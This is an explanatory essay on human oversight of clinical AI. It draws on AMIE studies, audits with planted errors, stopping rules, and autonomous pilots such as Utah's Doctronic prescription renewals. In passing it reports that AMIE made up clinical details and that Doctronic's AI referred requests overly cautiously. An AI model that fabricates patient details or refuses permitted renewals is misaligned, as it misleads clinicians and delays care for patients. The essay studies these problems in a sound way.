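Google has tested an arrangement that gives the software a larger role. Its research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes the patient's history but must not offer a diagnosis or advice specific to that patient. A second AI agent checks each message and rewrites any that break this rule.

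After the interview, AMIE drafts a clinical note, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician later reads these drafts alongside the full transcript and can edit any part of them. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation, so the patient gets no diagnosis or plan until she approves it.

The researchers tested this in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, less experienced primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same rule. More experienced physicians reviewed everyone's work without knowing who had done it.

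| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Less experienced physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Important warning symptoms covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

These results show that AMIE was good at this task, but the physicians' review added little to its diagnoses. Independent evaluators judged that the edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. They also thought the physician had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of scenarios. The reviewers did correct details AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up plans. Vedadi and colleagues note that part of the decline may be regression to the mean, since a very good draft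 has more room to get worse than better.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. Reviewers said editing was mentally demanding. AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers felt they had to write for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. Besides sending the message or requesting a follow-up, they wanted options such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

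The comparison put the human clinicians at a disadvantage because they had no training in interviewing patients by text while withholding their opinions, an unusual way for doctors to work. The reviewers were also untrained in their task and might improve with practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors. Google has since announced a randomised study of AI in ordinary virtual care with the US provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

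The physician in this arrangement has full authority over the plan, but she meets the patient only if she asks for a follow-up. If a breathless patient doesn't mention his swollen calf and AMIE doesn't ask, she won't learn about it from the transcript.

### What the hospital has to provide

A clinician can't give herself more time, protection from her manager or figures on how often a tool fails. These depend mostly on the hospital, and belong to what AMIA calls the governance and learning loops. The evidence for them is thin:

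| Measure | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Protected review time | The effect of time pressure, but not of a guaranteed allowance |
| Overrides without penalty | The effect of extra effort, outside medicine |
| Audits with known errors | Planted errors in experiments, but not routine audits |
| Monitoring of overrides and corrections | Tracking of unresolved alerts, with coaching, at Penda Health |
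| Practice without AI | No direct test of whether it preserves skill |
| Power to switch the tool off | Live supervision with stopping rules that nobody had to use |

For the most part, then, these measures are recommendations. Some are cheap enough to adopt without a trial, but protected time is expensive.

### Two hours for sixty drafts

Suppose a doctor receives 60 AI drafts a day, mostly notes and replies to patients, and needs two minutes to review each one properly. Reviewing them all would take two hours. If her clinic allows 30 minutes, she has 30 seconds per draft.

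A doctor who would have spent three hours a day writing these texts herself, at three minutes each, still needs two hours to check the software's drafts, so the software saves her one hour a day. If a manager fills all three hours with appointments, she loses the two hours she needs for checking. In a clinic with five such doctors, checking takes ten hours a day, which is more than one full-time post.

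The clinic has to block time in the schedule for checking drafts and adjust it as the number of drafts changes. At two minutes each, ninety drafts would need three hours. A clinic that can't spare the time could have the software write fewer drafts, first dropping those that take almost as long to check as to write.

There is some evidence that time pressure makes bad AI advice more harmful. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few such cases to detect a change. It did, however, move participants' answers closer to the AI's when the AI was wrong. The experiment supports avoiding time pressure, but it doesn't show whether two minutes per draft is enough in a clinic.

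### Overriding without a penalty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A hospital can therefore make rejecting an AI suggestion take no more clicks than accepting it. If it wants written reasons, it could ask for them in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

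Some legislators also want to protect clinicians from their employers. AB 2575, a 2026 California bill, would affirm health workers' right to override unsafe AI outputs without fear of retaliation, according to National Nurses United. The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the April version, says hospitals and clinics would have to tell staff they may override decision support when their judgement, the standard of care or the law requires it. Under an earlier version, a developer or hospital could not have escaped liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden the tool, according to the California Assembly.

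The Right to Override Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require health facilities and insurers to offer a human override and would protect staff who use it, according to Senator Markey's office. Nobody has tested whether such protection leads clinicians to correct AI errors more often, and it could also lead them to reject more good advice. A hospital that grants the right still needs to check how well clinicians use it.

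### Finding out whether clinicians catch errors

A hospital can directly measure how often clinicians correct the AI's errors by running an audit with known errors. It takes old cases with established answers, plants errors in some of the AI outputs, and mixes those outputs with correct ones. The hospital should do this in a copy of the system, because an error planted in a live record could affect a patient's care.

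Ghafouri tested AI checkers rather than clinicians, but the experiment's design is useful. Each faulty case was paired with a correct version, and a checker got credit only for flagging the faulty version more often. A doctor who rejected everything would catch every planted error but score zero, because she would also reject every correct version. Ghafouri also graded errors by the harm they could do, since missing a tenfold overdose matters more than missing a minor paperwork error.

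A hospital should be careful about using planted errors to judge individuals. A doctor who catches six of 20 planted errors has a measured correction rate of 30%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Results pooled across a department are more reliable, and staff are less likely to see the testing as a trap.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, so the hospital also needs to monitor real cases. Suppose clinicians accept the AI's advice in 900 of 1,000 cases and override it in 100. Specialists then review a random sample of each, and the hospital scales up their findings:

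| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepted | 855 | 45 |
| Clinician overrode | 60 | 40 |

If clinicians reached the right answer whenever they overrode wrong advice, they corrected 40 of the AI's 85 errors, a correction rate of 47%. They accepted 855 of its 915 correct answers, or 93%, and replaced the other 60 with wrong ones. Neither percentage can be calculated from the 10% override rate alone. Because their review introduced more errors than it corrected, the hospital would want to know how serious each kind was.

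Penda's experience with AI Consult suggests that monitoring can change behaviour, but managers shared the figures and coached staff at the same time, so the effect of monitoring alone is unknown.

A single audit can also go out of date as clinicians get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose giving some clinicians the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones would show whether clinicians come to rely on the tool more. Comparing clinicians who have just lost the tool with those who never had it would show how using it affected their unaided skill.

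### Practising without the tool and switching it off

Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for deskilling, but nobody knows how much a clinician needs. A department could set aside one session a month in which clinicians work without seeing the software's output, then compare it with their own answers. This would give them practice and show whether their unaided accuracy is falling. For tasks where the software is known to protect patients, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy, practising on stored cases would be safer than practising on live patients.

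Clinicians also need this practice because a hospital can switch off a tool only if its staff can work without it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a later AMIE study, provides the clearest example of the power to stop an AI. In the study, 100 real patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and had instructions to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of harm, the AI was distressing the patient, its advice could be clinically harmful, or the patient asked.

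The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. That is reassuring about AMIE, but with 100 patients the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 3%, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study also can't show whether the supervisors would have intervened in time if needed. A physician who watches every conversation from start to finish saves no time, so few clinics could keep this arrangement permanently.

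Before putting a tool into routine use, a hospital could write down rules for when to stop using it, such as after two serious errors of the same kind in a week or a sharp drop in accuracy following an update. It also has to name someone who can act on these rules at any hour without first calling the vendor. A drill would show whether that person knows how to switch the tool off and whether the night staff can manage until it comes back.

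## When should care go ahead without a clinician's approval?

A clinician who approves every AI decision protects patients only if she prevents more harm than she causes, and she could spend the time on other patients. The strongest case against requiring her approval runs as follows:

1. For some tasks, the AI alone makes fewer or less serious errors than a clinician who reviews its output.
2. Review takes time, so some patients wait longer for care or never get it.
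3. Waiting can harm a patient as much as a wrong decision, although nobody counts that harm against the reviewer.
4. For those tasks, a rule that requires approval therefore harms more patients than it protects.

As AI improves, a clinician's review becomes less likely to improve accuracy, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake. Even if review improves accuracy slightly, going ahead without approval can still be justified when review keeps many patients waiting.

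### Does the AI do better alone?

Two trials of GPT-4 led by Ethan Goh made this argument well known. In the first, published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, 50 US physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, though the researchers wrote its prompts and the physicians had no training in using it. In the second trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In Everett's later trial, the AI alone scored higher on average than physicians working with it.

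Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured potential harm instead of diagnostic skill in *First, do NOHARM*, which they have since updated with 2026 models. They adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm taking or omitting each one could cause. AI systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reviewer has to notice with nothing on the screen to prompt her.

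The study also tested 101 US generalist physicians on six cases each: two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but those who used it still scored below the leading models alone. The score combined a plan's completeness and correctness, weighted by the severity of errors. Wu and colleagues didn't report how often the physicians' plans could have caused severe harm, so the 2.9% can't be compared with a rate for physicians.

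The scoring probably favoured the models, because it penalised plans for leaving out any appropriate action, including advice and follow-up that a doctor might provide without writing them down. But the physicians also left out valuable suggestions that GPT-5.4 had shown them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI. The physicians evidently knew things that the AI had missed, but lost much of the benefit by discarding its good advice. A clinician may therefore help more by adding to an AI's plan than by deciding which parts of it to keep.

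Fewer studies have compared AI with physicians in real care. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025), in the Annals of Internal Medicine, had experts review 461 virtual urgent care visits in which an AI had suggested a diagnosis and treatment. The experts rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67%. The AI's vendor, K Health, funded the study, and the software made recommendations only when its confidence level was high enough. In the Boston study of Google's AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues found no clear difference between the AI and the clinic's physicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

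The evidence for the first step is strongest for writing a thorough plan from facts that someone has already collected, and weaker when the AI has to gather the facts itself, such as finding out that a patient's calf is swollen. Wu and colleagues also found that changing irrelevant details of a case made every model do worse, which is a reason to test a tool in the clinic before letting it work alone.

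### Eye screening without a specialist

Software has screened for diabetic eye disease without a clinician's approval since 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. Otherwise, it either recommends another test in 12 months or, if it detects more than mild disease, refers the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the patient and decides on treatment with them.

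In the trial that supported authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 819 people at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those without it. About one in eight people who needed a referral would therefore have been told to come back in a year. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next test will often catch a missed case in time if the patient returns.

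The main benefit of going ahead without a clinician's approval is better access to care. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the test, but only 22% of the second group had an eye examination within six months. Follow-up with human clinicians was still a problem, since about a third of the patients with abnormal AI results didn't see a specialist.

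Several such products are now on the US market, and the test has had its own billing code since 2021. Digital Diagnostics, which sells LumineticsCore, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses, while most vendors of decision-support software leave responsibility with the clinician.

### One radiologist where there used to be two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans needed both. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which software rated each scan's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The radiologists could see the rating, and on higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

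The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.0 in the other, with almost the same rate of false positives. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which include cancers that screening missed.

In the final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse. This is some reassurance about automation bias. Readers in the UK experiment missed more cancers when the AI had flagged nothing, but any such effect in MASAI was too small to produce a clear rise in interval cancers.

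MASAI supports removing the second reading from most scans. It doesn't show that software could clear the low-risk scans on its own, because a radiologist read every one.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a US company, could use AI to renew prescriptions. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes the process. A patient confirms his identity online and answers questions about his medicines and medical history, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send a renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers him to one of Doctronic's doctors. The programme covers about 190 drugs, including blood thinners. The AI may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

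Doctronic's AI prescription renewal programme was meant to reduce doctors' review in three phases. Doctors review every renewal in the first phase, 10% of cases in the second and a random sample in the third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme was still in the first phase after seven months, so patients had not yet received renewals without a doctor's approval.

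The results of the first five months are easier to follow for 1,000 hypothetical requests:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | about 655 |
| – only the second doctor agreed | about 43 |
| – neither doctor agreed | about 22 |
| AI referred the request to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor thought this overly cautious | about 87 |

On these figures, the AI was too cautious more often than too lenient. But the doctors worked for Doctronic, and a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. This method could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, since a second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun.

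The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information that the AI had collected. Suppose the man with heart failure asks to renew a drug that can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The most important fact may be a blood test result that he has never seen. If the chatbot doesn't have it, the reviewing doctor may not have it either, and her approval adds little. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to make access to patients' existing records a condition of the pilot. It compares the AI's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair, because a busy doctor may not open the record either. The state's slides list stronger requirements on records among the changes to the pilot.

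In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the programme. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that a patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal (*Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). That answers the objection only for the first phase. The state has since set up a working group with the board and removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list.

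About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found ways a user might deliberately misuse the system. Doctronic's founders say that about 30% of the harm from patients not taking their medicines comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. If so, easier renewals could help many people, but the pilot has not yet measured this.

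The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives patients some protection. It makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service and preserves injured patients' right to sue. The company must tell users they are dealing with AI, may not sell their data or use it for advertising, and must report monthly on how often its doctors and the AI agree. The state can end the agreement at any time.

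If doctors checked only a 10% sample of renewals, they could still estimate the error rate and correct the software, but most unsafe renewals would fall outside the sample. If one renewal in 200 were unsafe, 10,000 renewals would include 50 unsafe ones, and the sample would contain about five. The other 45 patients would depend on the AI to recognise a difficult case and refer it. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare oversight that relies on such referrals to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. They argue that AI is much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical exams.

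Utah has expanded its experiments. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems that have signed on. The state now lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case, according to *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026).

### Must a clinician own every decision?

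Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, a senior researcher on the NOHARM study, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But in an October commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, they argue that clinicians must keep responsibility for what happens after the diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their reasons. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and many patients differ from the people in the trials behind the guidelines. Good care therefore often departs from the textbook answer, and someone has to be accountable when it does. A clinician who will be held to account and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

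Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician doesn't own a decision unless she thinks it through herself and has something to lose if it goes badly. A doctor who approves 60 drafts in half an hour would not have thought each one through, so her approval alone wouldn't meet their standard. Whether they would require a clinician to consider every case depends on the decision.

Whoever sets the referral threshold for eye photographs chooses which risks patients should accept, because a lower threshold misses fewer cases but sends more healthy people to a specialist. Reading each photograph involves no further choice of that kind, so a clinician can take responsibility for the threshold without seeing every photograph. Renewing a prescription is similar if nothing has changed, because the patient and his doctor weighed the risks when he started the drug. A clinician could take responsibility for the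 questions and tests meant to detect a change.

Choosing the first drug for heart failure is different because one patient may accept dizziness in exchange for a longer life and another may not, and no rule written beforehand can settle the choice for both. Here the argument does support having a clinician think about the individual case. It is weaker if the patient can't see a clinician for months. The patient has an even larger stake in the outcome than the clinician does, so the clinician's stake is a poor reason to stop a patient who understands the options and would rather decide with an AI's help than wait.

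A clinician named as responsible for a whole service also needs the power to see the results, change the rules and stop the software. Doctronic's contract makes the company answerable to patients, but when Perrone wrote, none of the five people overseeing the programme for Utah was a doctor. The state has since formed an advisory group that includes clinicians.

### What evidence, and who pays?

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit that evaluates health technology, published a report in February 2026 on a workshop about autonomous clinical AI. The participants came from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. One of their two examples was software that prescribes medication for high blood pressure. Nearly half of US adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four of them has it under control.

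The participants wanted to compare AI with the care patients actually get, and to ask for stronger evidence where the risk is higher. For software that only advises, a review of past cases might be enough. Software that starts treatment by itself might need continuous monitoring and a minimum safety standard. One proposal was to give AI more independence as it proves reliable, as hospitals do with trainee doctors.

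PHTI says evidence is building for software that works with little or no supervision, but the randomised trials it cites tested tools that left the decision to a clinician. Those trials can show that the advice was good but not what happens when nobody checks it. PHTI also describes Utah's programme as working "without any human involvement", although doctors were reviewing every renewal.

The participants disagreed about how much evidence to require. Some expected hospitals with little money to accept less evidence, because their patients have worse alternatives. Accepting less could get care to people who have none, but it could also leave the patients with the fewest doctors using the least tested software, with nobody nearby to notice when it fails.

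PHTI left payment and liability outside the workshop's scope and planned a later workshop on payment, but participants raised both. They said that insurers don't usually reward the savings or better results that autonomous AI might bring, and that vendors may have to accept liability for what their software does on its own. Payment rules could also preserve nominal oversight, because a clinic that is paid only when a clinician takes part has a reason to collect her signature even where her review achieves nothing. But if insurers paid the full price for automated decisions, clinics could profit by removing clinicians whom patients need.

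### Which tasks are good candidates?

Five features matter most, and a task can do well on some of them and badly on others:

| | Diabetic eye screening | Renewing a prescription | Choosing a first heart failure drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually, at the next test | Depends on the drug | Often, if someone notices side effects early |
| Can someone check the result? | Yes, from the same photograph | Partly, because the patient's condition may have changed | Seldom, because good doctors may disagree |
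| Is the task narrow? | One disease and one kind of image | About 190 drugs in Utah | Many drugs and other illnesses |
| Does it depend on the patient's values? | Very little | Little, if nothing has changed | Heavily |
| What happens without the AI? | Often no eye test | A doctor's renewal, or a gap in treatment | A wait for a doctor, which may be short or long |

A mistake is reversible only if someone finds it in time. The risk of an error in eye screening is therefore reasonable only for patients who come back every year, so a clinic that uses the software needs a way to contact people who miss their next test.

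Even if nobody checks every result, a hospital needs to be able to check some of them to measure how often the software is wrong. Specialists can grade a sample of old photographs and get a reliable error rate. To get one for renewals, they would have to find out what happened to the patients.

A single rule for all 190 drugs on Utah's list will be too strict for some or too lax for others, so the state could set different rules for different drugs. A patient with stable hay fever could renew an antihistamine without a doctor, while renewing a blood thinner could require a recent blood test and a doctor's review.

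Autonomous software should have to do better than whatever else the clinic could do. If patients run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment, a doctor could write a longer prescription, or a pharmacist could handle the renewal, so the software should have to do better than those options as well as better than a missed dose. Where there is no doctor or pharmacist to ask, an AI that makes some mistakes may still be the safest choice, particularly for a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly.
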